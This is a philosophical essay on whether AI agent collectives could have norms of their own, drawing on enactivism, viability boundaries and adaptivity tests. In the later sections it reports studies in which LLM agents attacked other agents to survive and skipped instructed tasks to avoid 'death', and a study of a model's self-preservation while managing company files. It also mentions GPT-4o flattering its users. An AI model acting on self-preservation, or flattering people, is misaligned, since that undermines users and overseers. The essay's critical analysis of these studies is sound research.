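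*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) goes much further, arguing that language models trained on human feedback cannot be governed by any norms, their own or anyone else's. In this training, people rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings as a single score, and further training pushes the language model towards higher-scoring answers. Accuracy, politeness and safety all end up on one scale, where a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. Sarma thinks a system can be governed by a norm only if it has limits that no gain can outweigh, and an alarm that halts the process when it is about to cross one. An autopilot keeps optimising with bad data when its instruments contradict each other, where a pilot would stop trusting them.

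Sarma's argument assumes that maximising the objective determines every step the system takes. That describes the aim of training better than the result. A trained network computes its answers without using the reward, and experiments are needed to find out whether it contains anything like a firm limit. The argument also has a problem of scope, because a bacterium swimming towards sugar is the standard example of a system with a norm of its own, yet it has no inviolable limits of the kind Sarma describes. Keshet's argument is similarly demanding, since it concerns moral responsibility and requires an agent that can make commitments. Even if both are right about accountability, they have not shown that things cannot go well or badly for an AI system.

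A reward can nevertheless track an intrinsic norm. A designer might make a robot's reward fall as its battery drains, so that the robot learns to recharge. If the designer then reverses the signal, the robot will learn to run its battery flat, and it will stop working even though it has fully succeeded by the standard of its reward. If the robot has any norm of its own here, that norm comes from what the robot needs to keep running, and the reward tracks that need only if the designer sets it up to do so.

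### Goals that nobody intended

AI systems often pursue things that their makers did not want. Cuffari and colleagues recount that early commercial chatbots tended to flatter their users, and that OpenAI's GPT-4o did so enough to draw public criticism. Sarma regards flattery as a predictable result of training on human approval. Since no developer sets out to make a model praise bad ideas, someone might think that flattery is the model's own aim.

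The aim of flattering people isn't intrinsic to the model, as the answer to the third question shows. Nobody specified the aim, and developers have been working to remove it. But a model that stops flattering people keeps running exactly as before, because it never needed to flatter anyone. A goal that designers didn't intend isn't necessarily one the system needs.

*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) compares AI systems to a bed. A bed's function, to be slept on, comes from the people who make and use it, but the wood keeps its own properties and can still burn or rot. Similarly, an AI system's objectives come from training, deployment and institutions, while its materials keep their own properties. The carpenter does not intend the bed to rot, and rotting is not a goal of the bed either. In the same way, a system can depart from its design simply because the designer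 did not foresee every effect of its materials or training.

An unintended goal can ruin the system that has it. In Dennett's example, another robot persuades his robot to abandon its mission for a new one, which may be suicidal. Disobedience is good evidence that the designer's control has limits. To know whether the disobedient system has anything at stake in the norm, we must also ask what would happen to it if it failed to achieve the new goal.

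The same is true of groups. If all 40 agents in the example fleet started flattering customers against the operator's wishes, the operator would have a control problem. The flattery would matter for the fleet itself only if it raised or lowered the fleet's income.

### Two versions of the fleet, three questions

The treasury norm has much the same origin in versions A and B of the example fleet. In both, people started a business that costs $400 a day to run, and people decided who would pay for any shortfall. The first question therefore gives no reason to treat the two versions differently.

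The second question separates the fleet's instructions from its needs. In either version the operator may be able to rewrite the agents' instructions, though this has to be checked for each real system. Suppose the operator of version B tells the agents to translate documents instead of writing software, and income falls to $390 a day. The norm of writing good software disappears immediately, but the fleet still needs to cover its costs of $400 a day. At a loss of $10 a day, the treasury lasts 1,200 days. To remove that need while costs stay the same, the operator would have to start paying the difference, which would turn version B into version A.

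The versions differ on the third question. When income stays below costs, the operator keeps version A running, but version B stops once its treasury is empty.

If the language model that the fleet is built on also serves thousands of other customers, it will keep running for them after the fleet has stopped. Barandiaran and Almendros can therefore be right that the model has nothing at risk, even though the fleet has a good deal at risk.

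This narrows the second premise of the enactive argument, which says that people build, power and instruct AI systems. The fact that people built version B is no reason to deny that it has norms of its own. Because people also instruct it, many of its norms are theirs, but not necessarily all. People only partly power version B, since the fleet buys its computing with what it earns. But the fleet might keep working in exactly the same way as its treasury drained, in which case it would depend on its income and do nothing to protect it.

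## Testing for self-regulation near the limits of survival

A version B fleet that ran unchanged until its treasury was empty would depend on its money only as a candle depends on its wax. In a debate that began with living cells, enactivists disagree about whether such dependence is enough for a norm or whether the system must also act to protect itself.

### Why self-production gives only an all-or-nothing norm

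Weber and Varela derived an organism's norms from the fact that it produces itself. Ezequiel Di Paolo, who later helped formulate the three conditions of agency, objected in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) that self-production alone gives an all-or-nothing norm. For example, when a person falls from a cliff, their cells keep making their own components on the way down. By the standard of self-production, nothing is wrong until the person hits the ground, and after that the person no longer exists, so nothing can be better or worse for them.

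If self-production is the only standard, a well-fed bacterium is no better off than one an hour from starvation, because both are still producing themselves. Di Paolo concluded that graded norms, which allow one state to be better or worse than another, require adaptivity, the capacity to detect approaching breakdown and act to prevent it.

The idea has a simple geometry. Let V be the set of states in which a system exists, and ∂V the edge of that set, called the *viability boundary*. McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, define precisely what it takes to cross the edge. If x is the system's state, F(x) the direction and speed at which the state is changing, and n(x) an arrow pointing straight out of V, the system ceases to exist when

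x is on ∂V and F(x) · n(x) > 0

The product is positive when the state is moving outwards. A fleet with an empty treasury and an income that exactly covers its costs is on the boundary but not moving outwards, so it carries on.

Now let d(x) be the distance from the present state to the boundary. A system is adaptive if, in at least some circumstances where d is small:

1. it responds differently depending on whether d is shrinking or growing, and
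2. its response slows the shrinking or turns it into growth, so that the state does not reach ∂V while moving outwards.

McShaffrey and Beer distinguish death, which happens at a single moment on the boundary, from dying, which takes time and happens inside V. Adaptivity is about what a system does while it is dying.

### Blubber and shivering

A system can also stay inside its boundary through *robustness*, which means withstanding a disturbance without having to detect it. Blubber keeps a seal warm whether or not anything in the seal registers the cold. Shivering, by contrast, begins when the body cools and helps to warm it again. An observer who checked only whether the seal survived the winter could not tell whether blubber or shivering had kept it alive.

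The British cyberneticist Ross Ashby set out the framework for this subject in *Design for a Brain* (1952). He used the term *essential variables* for quantities, such as body temperature, that must stay within limits for an organism to live. The organism survives as long as its state stays within the region these limits enclose. Later researchers often called any behaviour that kept the animal within this region adaptive. Di Paolo's definition also requires the system to distinguish courses that lead towards the boundary from those that lead away.

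Barandiaran and Moreno (2008) argue in *Adaptivity* that an adaptive system needs a regulatory subsystem, partly separate from the processes it regulates, that can switch between different ways of running them. In the example fleet, this subsystem would register the state of the treasury and be able to change how many agents run or what they do. Without such a regulator, a large treasury is only a passive buffer, like blubber.

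### A simulated cell and its norms

Di Paolo's definition does not specify how close to the boundary a system must get before it needs to respond. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, tried to make degrees of closeness measurable. They also wanted to combine two approaches that earlier models had kept separate. Some modellers had set the boundary by hand and studied behaviour inside it, while others had let a boundary emerge from a simulated metabolism but left behaviour out.

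Their simulated cell contains two quantities. A is the concentration of the cell's own chemicals, which make more of themselves, and F is the concentration of food. Two units of A and one of F become three units of A. The reaction can also run backwards, and A decays all the time. The concentration of A therefore changes as follows:

dA/dt = −0.45A³/6 + FA²/2 − A

If F stays at 1.4, a cell that starts with A above about 1.76 settles at 7.57, while a cell that starts below 1.76 declines to zero. If F stays below about 1.09, every cell declines to zero, whatever its starting A. For example, when a cell's A is 5, it rises at a rate of about 3.1 if F is 1.4 and falls at a rate of about 1.9 if F is 1.0. Whether a cell is in danger therefore depends on both its own state and its surroundings.

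Barandiaran and Egbert divide the living states into three regions. In the *viable region*, the cell will survive if the food supply stays as it is. In the *precarious region*, it will die unless the food supply improves. (This sense of "precarious" is narrower than the general one, which applies to every cell, even a thriving one.) In the *terminal region*, the cell will die however much the food supply improves, because food can't get through the membrane quickly enough.

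At each point in the precarious region, one can calculate the smallest steady increase in food that would bring the cell back to the viable region in time. Barandiaran and Egbert call the map of these increases the *normative field*. A cell with plenty of A and little food needs only a small increase because it has time, while a cell short of both needs a large one. Unlike self-production, the normative field allows for degrees of trouble and for recovery.

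They then gave the cell a way of moving, modelled on *E. coli*. It swims straight while food is increasing and turns in a random direction when food is decreasing, with some random error. Behaviour counts as *norm-following* if its effect correlates positively with the normative field. In one set of runs, three cells started at different distances from the richest food. One left the precarious region, wandered back into it, and recovered again. Another was following the norm, heading the right way, when it entered the terminal region and died. So if a collective takes sensible measures and still collapses, the collapse does not show that it lacked adaptivity.

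The simulation does not settle whether the cell ought to survive. Barandiaran and Egbert call norms "virtual", meaning that no mechanism in the cell contains them and that they are facts about what would have to change for the cell to go on. A sceptic can accept all these facts and still deny that they amount to an "ought". The model does contribute a boundary that follows from the cell's own reactions rather than one drawn by the modellers, although they did choose the reaction rates.

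The model also shows that a cell can follow a norm without being adaptive. The simulated cell swims towards food in the same way whether its own reserves, A, are high or low, so its movement responds to only one of the two quantities that fix its distance from the boundary. Barandiaran and Egbert admit that such a cell follows its norms blindly, and they suggest making its movement sensitive to A as well. Many species of bacteria do adjust their swimming to the state of their metabolism.

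### The test applied to a collective

The same ideas yield a test that someone could run on a collective of AI agents:

1. Find the boundary, the condition in which the collective itself stops. (Whether software can cease to exist in the relevant sense is a further question, as is whether bankruptcy would count for a firm.)
2. Push the collective towards the boundary and record whether it responds before reaching it.
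3. Repeat the push from different distances, with everything else the same, and see whether the response changes.

In version B, the boundary is an empty treasury. Suppose the push is the fall in income to $300 a day, so the fleet loses $100 a day and its treasury will be empty in 120 days. One fleet might run unchanged until the money is gone, while another might cut itself to 30 agents, which lowers its computing costs to $300 a day and stops the loss.

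The cut works only if income fell because there was less work. At the old rate of $11 per agent a day, 30 agents can do up to $330 worth of jobs a day, so they can do the $300 worth that remains. If income fell because prices fell, each agent now earns $7.50 a day and costs $10. Thirty agents would earn $225 and cost $300, and the treasury would last 160 days instead of 120. Barandiaran and Egbert call a precarious region *futile* when nothing the system can do will save it. A fleet whose only remedy is to shrink would be in a futile region, though its cuts would still be in the right direction.

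The third step needs at least two starting points. The table compares three fleets after a shortage of work has cut income to $300 a day, first with the full treasury and then with only $3,000.

| What the fleet does | Treasury of $12,000 | Treasury of $3,000 | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs unchanged | Stops after 120 days | Stops after 30 days | Robust for a time, not adaptive |
| Cuts to 30 agents whenever income falls below costs | Cuts at once | Cuts at once | Protects itself, but takes no account of distance |
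| Cuts to 30 agents when 60 days of money remain | Cuts after 60 days | Cuts at once | Adaptive |

The middle fleet resembles the simulated cell. It may well survive longer than the adaptive fleet, since it never lets its reserves run down. But the test is for how a system regulates itself, and a fixed rule can also keep reserves from running down.

A normative field for the fleet is easy to calculate if recovery has to be gradual. Suppose the fleet is losing $100 a day, keeps all 40 agents, and wins back customers so that its daily balance improves by r dollars each day. It will lose about 100²/(2r) dollars before it breaks even. To avoid running out of money first, it needs r to be at least about $0.42 with $12,000 in hand, $1.67 with $3,000, and $5 with $1,000. An adaptive fleet should therefore try harder to find customers as the treasury shrinks, even if the daily loss has not changed.

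### Language models in a world where agents die

Researchers have put language-model agents into simulations in which they can run out of energy. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes one based on Sugarscape, a well-known simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents gather food on a grid. The new version had a grid of 30 by 30 squares. An agent used two units of energy to take a step and one to stand still, while a food source supplied 50. Agents could share energy, kill one another and take the victim's energy, or use 150 units to produce offspring. An agent without energy died and disappeared from the simulation.

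The instructions gave the agents no goal of surviving. In one experiment, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials. These percentages are consistent with only six trials per condition, so small differences between models mean little.

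In another experiment, the instructions did set a task, to fetch treasure from the north of the grid. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models complied every time. When it led through poison that the instructions described as deadly, compliance fell to 33.3% for GPT-4o and three other models. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went through the poison every time.

Masumori and Ikegami describe the results of the two-agent trials as evidence of genuine survival instincts. They suggest that the models absorbed these in training, because people's writing is full of reasoning about survival. That origin does not by itself count against the instincts being genuine. Natural selection presumably tuned the bacterium's swimming, which still serves the bacterium's needs. The agents' behaviour would likewise serve a need of theirs if it tracked how close they were to running out of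 energy.

The evidence on that point is mostly unfavourable. Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence to the instructions telling the agents they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50% to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's change as a sign that its aggression had been more than game-playing. But the added sentence didn't change the agents' energy, the energy their actions used, or what happened when it reached zero, so the conduct of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash depended at least partly on how their situation was described.

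The original description was not neutral either. Agents were told that they would die without energy and could kill for it, and a status report listed each agent's descendants and the number of steps it had survived. In preliminary trials, milder words for killing produced similar behaviour, so the word itself was not responsible. A better test would vary the energy while keeping the text the same. The two-agent trials always began at 20 units, so they can't show whether the response grows as agents get closer to running out of energy.

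*Survive at All Costs* (2026) examines a language model managing a company's financial files under threat, and also links such conduct to a self-preservation trait within the model. If a model has the same trait in every situation, finding it in one of them is poor evidence that the system there needs anything.

The two-agent trials also show why the judge has to say first which system is being judged. If both agents stand still, each lasts about 20 steps. If one kills the other at the start, the survivor has 40 units and lasts about 40 steps. The killing therefore doubles the time the pair lasts, if the pair is counted as continuing while at least one member is alive. The same arithmetic applies to a fleet that closes ten of its agents. However, the reasons that Masumori and Ikegami quote from attacking agents are about the attacker's own survival, and nothing in them suggests that the agents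 were regulating the pair.

### Helping the group towards its limit

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a group. The researchers gave each of five small language models an energy budget that shrank as the model generated text, faster for larger models. The agents earned energy by answering exam questions. An agent that reached zero switched off, but another could revive it by donating energy. Each run lasted up to 30 rounds, with five runs in each setting. The instructions named survival as the main motivation, so we learn nothing about the agents from their wish to stay active alone. The paper uses "survival" only as an analogy.

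A donation can switch an agent back on, so switching off is not a true boundary for an agent. The group's boundary is the state in which all five agents are off, because none is left to donate.

Agents instructed to maximise their own energy never donated. The two largest models lasted an average of 14 and 5.2 rounds, while the three smallest stayed active throughout every run and earned more than they spent. Agents instructed to maximise the whole group's energy made 59 donations to the two largest models over the five runs. Those two models lasted longer, but on average they earned less than half of what they spent. Two of the three small models now ran out of energy in some runs, and none of the five models earned as much as it spent, so the instruction to look after the group brought it nearer to its boundary.

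When Hansen and colleagues removed the extra charge for larger models, no agent ran out of energy and none donated. The agents seem to have treated donations mainly as a way to revive others that had already switched off.

A further experiment halved the number of available jobs. Several agents spent less energy per round and stayed idle more often, which could reflect caution about scarcity. Hansen and colleagues consider this only suggestive, because the changes were fairly small and varied between agents. They also mention that a shorter list of jobs might have made the choice simpler. A test that kept the list the same and varied only the energy would separate the two explanations.

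### Regulators that protect somebody else's limit

A sophisticated thermostat appears to pass the second and third steps of the test, because it turns on the heat before the pipes freeze and turns it up further as the house gets colder. So does *cloud autoscaling*, in which software rents more servers when a website becomes busy and gives them up when it becomes quiet. Suppose engineers want each server to be busy 60% of the time. If ten servers are busy 72% of the time, the software increases their number to 12, and if they are busy 90% of the time, to 15. The software responds well before the servers fail, and it adds more servers when the danger of failure is greater.

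The thermostat and the scaling software both fail at the first step. The thermostat can still work after the house freezes, and the software keeps running even if the website becomes so slow that its customers leave. The engineers could change the software's target from 60% to 40%, and it would maintain the new figure just as reliably. Barandiaran and Moreno make the same point about thermostats and target-seeking missiles, which correct their behaviour according to a goal that somebody else set.

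A rule about money is harder to classify, because an engineer's limit may be close to the fleet's own. Suppose the operator of version B programs the fleet to cut its numbers when the treasury falls to $6,000. At a loss of $100 a day, the fleet cuts with 60 days left. If the price of computing doubles, the 40 agents cost $800 a day against an income of $300, and $6,000 lasts only 12 days, but the fleet still doesn't cut until the treasury falls to $6,000. Changing the real limit without changing the rule therefore shows that the fleet was responding to the engineer's figure. A fleet that estimated its remaining days from current prices would cut its numbers much earlier.

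The judge should also find out whether the regulation happens inside the fleet. Barandiaran and Moreno observe that when a person steers a robot away from danger by remote control, the adaptivity belongs to the person. Likewise, if the operator watches the treasury and closes agents by hand, the adaptivity belongs to the operator. If a program makes the cuts, it more plausibly belongs to the fleet when the fleet's income pays to run it, because the program then depends on the treasury it protects. If the operator pays to run it, the program is an outside regulator, like the thermostat on the wall. An engineer may have written the rule in either case, but as with the altered bacterium, this does not decide whose norm the rule serves.

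### Objections to calling this a norm

Barandiaran (2025) keeps to the general view in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still grounding norms in systems that maintain themselves far from equilibrium and last only while matter and energy flow through them. Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo think that talk of norms adds little here. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water, but nobody says that it ought to. They argue that dispositions can explain some living processes better than norms can. Drawing on Wittgenstein, they also argue that ascribing norms to agents without a social life is deeply paradoxical.

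Dispositions explain how the simulated cell moves. But the same disposition to swim towards food can save one cell and act too late to save another, and the normative field represents this difference. Someone who dislikes the word "norm" could speak instead of what the cell needs to continue, without changing any step of the test. The remaining disagreement is whether such a need should be called a norm, which no experiment on a collective could decide.

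Barrett argues in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* that norms, as enactivists define them, only specify what a system should avoid. States that threaten its existence are bad, but no safe state is better than another. Barrett doubts that this standard can account for creativity, enjoyment or growth. If a system changes for the better while escaping danger, the improvement counts as luck under this definition, because the system was only aiming to get back to safety.

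The normative field does not answer this objection, because it measures degrees of danger and, as Barandiaran and Egbert note, is zero throughout the viable region. Their best reply, elsewhere in the paper, is that a state that looks safe for the whole organism may be precarious at a lower level of organisation. A sleeping animal is in no danger only because its heart and lungs keep working at every moment. There may therefore be very few states in which nothing is at stake.

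That reduces the neutral territory but does not answer Barrett's main complaint, because all of these lower-level norms also concern avoiding breakdown. This is a serious weakness in a theory of human values, but it matters less for judging a collective, since a system for which things can only go badly still has a norm. It does limit what the judge may conclude. If the example fleet grew tenfold, to 400 agents, its operator might be delighted, but nothing in the enactive account makes growth good for the fleet. The larger fleet would spend $4,000 a day on computing, so the same $12,000 would cover three days without income instead of 30.

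## Deciding whether metabolism is required

A version B fleet that cuts its number of agents when it has 60 days of money left passes the test for self-regulation. Jonas would still have denied that it had norms of its own, because it has no metabolism. Varela's broader notion of autonomy allows the opposite answer. The *strict position* is that only a body that builds itself from matter and energy can have norms of its own, while the *liberal position* is that any precarious organisation that sustains itself can have them, whatever it consists of. A judge who accepts the strict position can conclude here that the fleet has no norms of its own, since no fleet of language models builds itself a body.

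### What building a body adds

In *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three senses of "metabolism". In the weakest, a system metabolises if it uses energy, as every running program does. In a stronger sense, it must also have its own energy supply and budget it, as a battery-powered robot might. In the strongest, it must use that energy to build and maintain its own body. Boden was asking what counts as alive, and she thought the strongest sense ruled out both creatures that exist only inside a computer and robots without a biochemistry.

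Version B uses energy, and if money can stand in for energy, it also keeps an energy budget. It lacks metabolism only in the strongest sense, the one the strict position relies on.

A protocell, a simplified precursor of the living cell, shows what that sense involves. Barandiaran describes one with three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste and M is a membrane molecule. One turn of the cycle converts one A and one unit of food into two A's, one unit of waste and one membrane molecule. The membrane holds the chemicals together and controls how fast food enters. If B produces too little M, the membrane falls apart. If the membrane admits food too slowly, the cycle runs down, and if it admits food too fast, the cell bursts. The needs of the other parts determine what each part has to do, and each part exists because the cycle made it.

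*Pregnant Agencies* attributes the precariousness of organisms to a tension between producing themselves and keeping themselves distinct from their surroundings. A cell would starve if it sealed itself off completely and dissolve if it let everything through, so it has to keep acting to avoid both. Decay alone doesn't distinguish organisms, because everything far from equilibrium tends to decay.

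These are good reasons to care about self-production, but they don't obviously require chemistry. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, argue that different components could form the same self-producing organisation, "yet not any components". The components must be able to transform one another as molecules do, so that the product of one process becomes the material or tool for the next, whereas machines usually work with fixed parts.

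Version B falls short of this standard because its parts do not make one another. Its earnings pay for computing, but the agents stay as the model's developer and the operator left them. A fleet whose agents retrained one another's models and rebuilt one another's software would come closer to meeting it, even without any chemistry.

### A habit that keeps itself going

The liberal position starts from the enactive idea of autonomy. *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition* defines an autonomous system as a set of processes that depend on one another and form a unit in whatever domain they exist in, which need not be chemical. *The Enactive Approach to Habits* applies the same idea to patterns of behaviour such as bad habits and addictions. Smoking makes further smoking more likely, and the habit can grow stronger while the smoker's health declines. If a habit has norms, they need not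 be the same as the norms of the smoker's body.

Egbert and Barandiaran, who built the simulated cell with the normative field, also simulated a robot that runs on habits. Its control system, the *iterant deformable sensorimotor medium*, is a record of what the robot has done. At any moment, the robot's sensor readings and motor settings define a point in an abstract space. As the robot moves, the medium stores markers showing where the point was and which way it was heading. When the robot later comes near a marker again, the marker pushes the motors to change as they did before. Each marker has a weight, w, and heavier markers push harder:

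dw/dt = r − 1

The reinforcement r is large while the robot is near the marker and close to zero when it is far away. A marker therefore gains weight while the robot repeats the behaviour and fades when it doesn't.

Suppose a robot circles a lamp. Each lap adds six units to a marker's weight, and the marker loses one unit a second (these figures are invented). If a lap takes four seconds, the marker gains a net two units per lap. If somebody moves the lamp so that a lap takes eight seconds, the marker loses a net two units per lap, and the habit eventually disappears. The robot itself is unharmed and may take up another habit.

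The pattern arguably counts as an individual, because the behaviour maintains the markers and the markers produce the behaviour. It is also a source of the interaction, since the markers move the motors. It is less certain that the pattern has norms. An interruption can end the habit, so it has something to fail at. In simulations, some of these patterns also adjust to a changed environment in ways that help them last. That alone does not establish adaptivity in Di Paolo's sense, which requires the pattern to respond to how close it is to fading.

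A more basic objection is that the markers fade because the modellers put "−1" in the equation. Without it, the habit would persist even if the robot never repeated it.

### What needs upkeep and what doesn't

In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) provide a way to make this objection precise. They divide precariousness into systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. Roughly, a system has systemic fragility if some disturbances would destroy it, processual fragility if its processes would stop without one another, and thermodynamic fragility if it would run down without a flow of energy. For each kind, they ask which aspects of the system are built into its definition, and which emerge and would disintegrate without upkeep.

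Their toy model is the *glider*, a pattern in the Game of Life. This program, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, an on-square stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an off-square comes on if exactly three are. All other squares are off. A glider has five on-squares. At every step two of them go off and two others come on, and after four steps the pattern has moved one square diagonally. Like Jonas's organism, the glider outlasts its parts. None of its squares could stay on alone, but the grid and the rule need no upkeep.

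The same question can be put to the other cases.

| System | What disappears without upkeep | What the system does not have to maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Its molecules and membrane | The laws of chemistry |
| Simulated habit | The weights of the markers | The robot's body and the equation for the weights |
| Glider | The pattern of on-squares | The grid and the rule |
| Version B | The running of the 40 agents | The agents' files and the supplier's machines |

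Every system, including the bacterium, relies on conditions it does not produce, but some systems rely on more of them than others. A bacterium has to make the components that do its work, whereas the fleet's files would survive for a long time without maintenance.

McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026), in *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology*, ask a similar question about the viability boundary. They call viability *extrinsic* if a modeller sets the conditions for death and *intrinsic* if those conditions follow from what the system needs to keep itself going. In most cell models, viability is extrinsic. For example, a simulated tumour cell might die when its oxygen falls below a level the modeller chose.

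*Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes software that copies itself with mutations over 1,000 generations. Its designers set the limit for survival with a rule that removes any cell whose output falls below a threshold. The paper calls the system autopoietic, but only in the descriptive sense that it continually regenerates its components.

A glider needs no such rule about death. McShaffrey and colleagues explain that one can work out from the ordinary rules of the Game of Life which surroundings let the pattern re-form at the next step and which break it up. Software can therefore have limits that no programmer specified. This weakens the strict position if that position assumes that people must impose every limit in a program. But it does not show that gliders have norms, because a glider cannot detect an obstacle or turn away from one, and few people would say that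 it has anything to lose.

The computing supplier partly imposes Version B's boundary. It decided that unpaid machines stop, and it could instead allow a month's credit. But somebody has to pay for the electricity, so the limit isn't just a number in a program.

### Simulated storms and stored files

Searle argued that a simulation should not be treated as the real thing, since a simulated fire burns nothing down and a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. By the same reasoning, a simulated metabolism need not be a metabolism, because its "food" is a number and nothing starves when that number reaches zero.

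Researchers who model life in software don't all accept this. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* cites earlier work as showing that autopoietic entities are possible in computational media. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) studies grids of identical cells that grow and repair a pattern, and finds that the pattern lasts only because the cells keep changing. The paper calls this an "empirical analogue of precariousness", which seems about right. However, the pattern stays intact in memory if the whole program is paused, while a living cell at room temperature could not stop all its activity unharmed.

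Searle's argument has less force against the example fleet, because the fleet runs a real business rather than simulating one. Its customers receive working code and pay money, which buys computing for the fleet. This loop exists outside any program, although it is not a metabolism.

The stored files are a harder problem because a file on a disk is a *conservative* structure in Barandiaran's sense. Like a rock, it stays as it is if left alone, whereas *dissipative* structures, such as the rolling currents in a heated layer of liquid, vanish when the heat stops. *Motility at the origin of life* (2013) draws the same contrast between a structure maintained by a flow of energy and an inert one that resists decay. Barandiaran does not start his account of agency from machines, partly because they need people to design and maintain them.

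A defender of the fleet can reply that the fleet is the running agents, not their files, and that these agents need constant power and stop when it fails. Cells also contain conservative structures, such as molecules that need no energy to keep their shape. Barandiaran himself says that chemistry can build complex organisations because it combines such structures with ones that do need energy. DNA can survive for thousands of years in a frozen mammoth, but that does not mean the living mammoth had nothing at risk. The reply is sound, although unlike the mammoth, which made its own DNA, the fleet did not make its files.

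A candle flame also needs power. *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons* describes how a flame keeps itself hot enough to burn by vaporising wax, drawing in fresh oxygen and getting rid of waste. The philosopher Mark Bickhard calls this *simple* self-maintenance. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) contrasts it with *recursive* self-maintenance, in which a system switches between processes to keep itself going as conditions change. A bacterium does this when it tumbles and sets off in a new direction, but a flame can't do anything different when the wax runs low. A version B fleet that cuts itself to 30 agents in time is more like the bacterium, so the case for its having norms depends on the switching as well as the power supply.

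Another response is to do without a stored copy. In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed *mortal computation*, in which a program learns to exploit the peculiarities of one piece of hardware. What it learns is useless on any other machine, so it is lost when the hardware fails. Hinton wanted to save energy and reduce manufacturing costs, but his proposal would also mean that a program's death could not be reversed from a backup.

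But being perishable is not enough, since a light bulb is perishable too. *Glamour muscles* (2023) argues that physical forces must be able to change the constraints that make a machine what it is, at the risk of wrecking it. If heat happens to affect one component of a machine, and the component receives energy for its upkeep only when its reaction to heat proves useful, it could develop into a temperature sensor. An image classifier won't become sensitive to temperature unless someone provides for this in advance, even if that sensitivity would improve its accuracy. On this view, mortal hardware would remove the backup without giving the program any way to maintain itself. The agents in the example fleet aren't tied to their hardware in any case, since they can move to another server when one breaks.

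### Who benefits from the norm?

Defenders of the liberal position also have to explain whose good a self-sustaining organisation serves. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, argues that theories of self-organisation fail to do this. He imagines three kinds of molecule, where A speeds up the production of B, B of C, and C of A. Their numbers grow, but it is hard to say what has benefited. The old molecules have not, because the new ones are different molecules. García-Valdecasas also rejects the answer that the set or the type of molecule has benefited, because sets and types are only abstractions.

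He extends the objection to Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who base purposes on *closure of constraints*, a network of structures that channel a system's processes and maintain one another. He thinks they show that some things are necessary for others, but not that anything happens for the sake of a beneficiary. Hearts are necessary for heart attacks as well as for circulating blood. Similarly, the fleet's treasury is necessary for embezzling from it as well as for buying computing.

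The best organisational reply is to ask whether each effect helps maintain the system that produces it. Circulation feeds the tissues that keep the heart working, while a heart attack maintains nothing. Moreno and Mossio hold that each constraint exists only insofar as it helps maintain the whole, which in turn maintains it. The beneficiary can then be the particular whole that would cease to exist without the contribution, and we need not look for a further self inside it. The same test distinguishes the treasury's purchases of computing, which keep the income coming in, from embezzlement, which does not.

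The reply is less convincing for the three molecules, which also sustain one another. Maturana and Varela excluded such cases because an independent container, such as a flask, holds the chemicals together. García-Valdecasas finds this exclusion arbitrary in a theory about organisation. He bases his own solution on Terrence Deacon's *autogen*, a hypothetical structure in which a by-product of the reactions assembles itself into a shell that surrounds them and keeps them from exhausting their materials. If the shell breaks open where materials are available, the reactions restart and can rebuild it. For García-Valdecasas, the beneficiary is the integrity of this whole.

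His answer is still organisational, but it usefully adds that the processes must restrain one another before they use up what they depend on. A fleet that spends at full size until its treasury is empty does not meet this requirement, while one that shrinks in time arguably does.

Asking who benefits is particularly helpful when a fleet has copies. If someone runs the fleet's files twice, there are two fleets with separate treasuries, and one can go bankrupt while the other prospers. The beneficiary can only be a particular running fleet with its own money. The program they share is a type, like a type of molecule, and gains nothing from either treasury.

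### Starting version B again from a backup

Suppose version B has stopped because its income fell to $300 a day and its treasury ran out. Two months later, a former customer finds the saved files and restarts the 40 agents with $400. If income is still $300 a day, the money lasts four days. If income has returned to $440, the fleet can carry on without further help.

A defender of the strict position will see this as confirming Jonas's view of machines. When the money ran out, the fleet stood idle but went on existing, so nothing was at stake for it.

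On the liberal position, the answer depends on whether the fleet now running is the same one as before. If it is, it survived two months with an empty treasury, so its viability boundary would be the loss of the last usable copy rather than the loss of its money. If it is a new fleet of the same design, the old fleet ended when its money ran out, and keeping money in the treasury was one of the old fleet's own norms.

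Organisms can also stop and start. McShaffrey and colleagues note that some dormant organisms have almost no metabolic activity but can still revive, which makes it hard to tell whether they are viable. They cite a suggestion that dormant yeast cells die when they lose the ability to express their genes, that is, to use their genetic information. The capacity to resume activity seems to matter more than current activity. Defenders of the strict position have to allow for this too, or say that a dormant spore has almost no norms until it revives.

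However, a spore revives using its own machinery once conditions are right, and an autogen re-forms from its own parts. The fleet's files do nothing until somebody pays for computing and starts them. The files could also start two fleets at once, and they could not both be the old one. These differences favour treating a restart as a new fleet, but they aren't decisive. A bacterium also divides into two cells with equal claims to be the original, and nobody concludes from this that it had no norms before it divided.

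Version B's parts do not make one another, and this is therefore a stronger reason to deny that it has norms of its own than the possibility of a backup. Someone who thinks such norms require self-production, whether chemical or not, should deny that version B has them even if no copy exists. Someone who requires only a precarious, self-sustaining organisation can accept that it has them, provided that it regulates itself and that running out of money really ends it.

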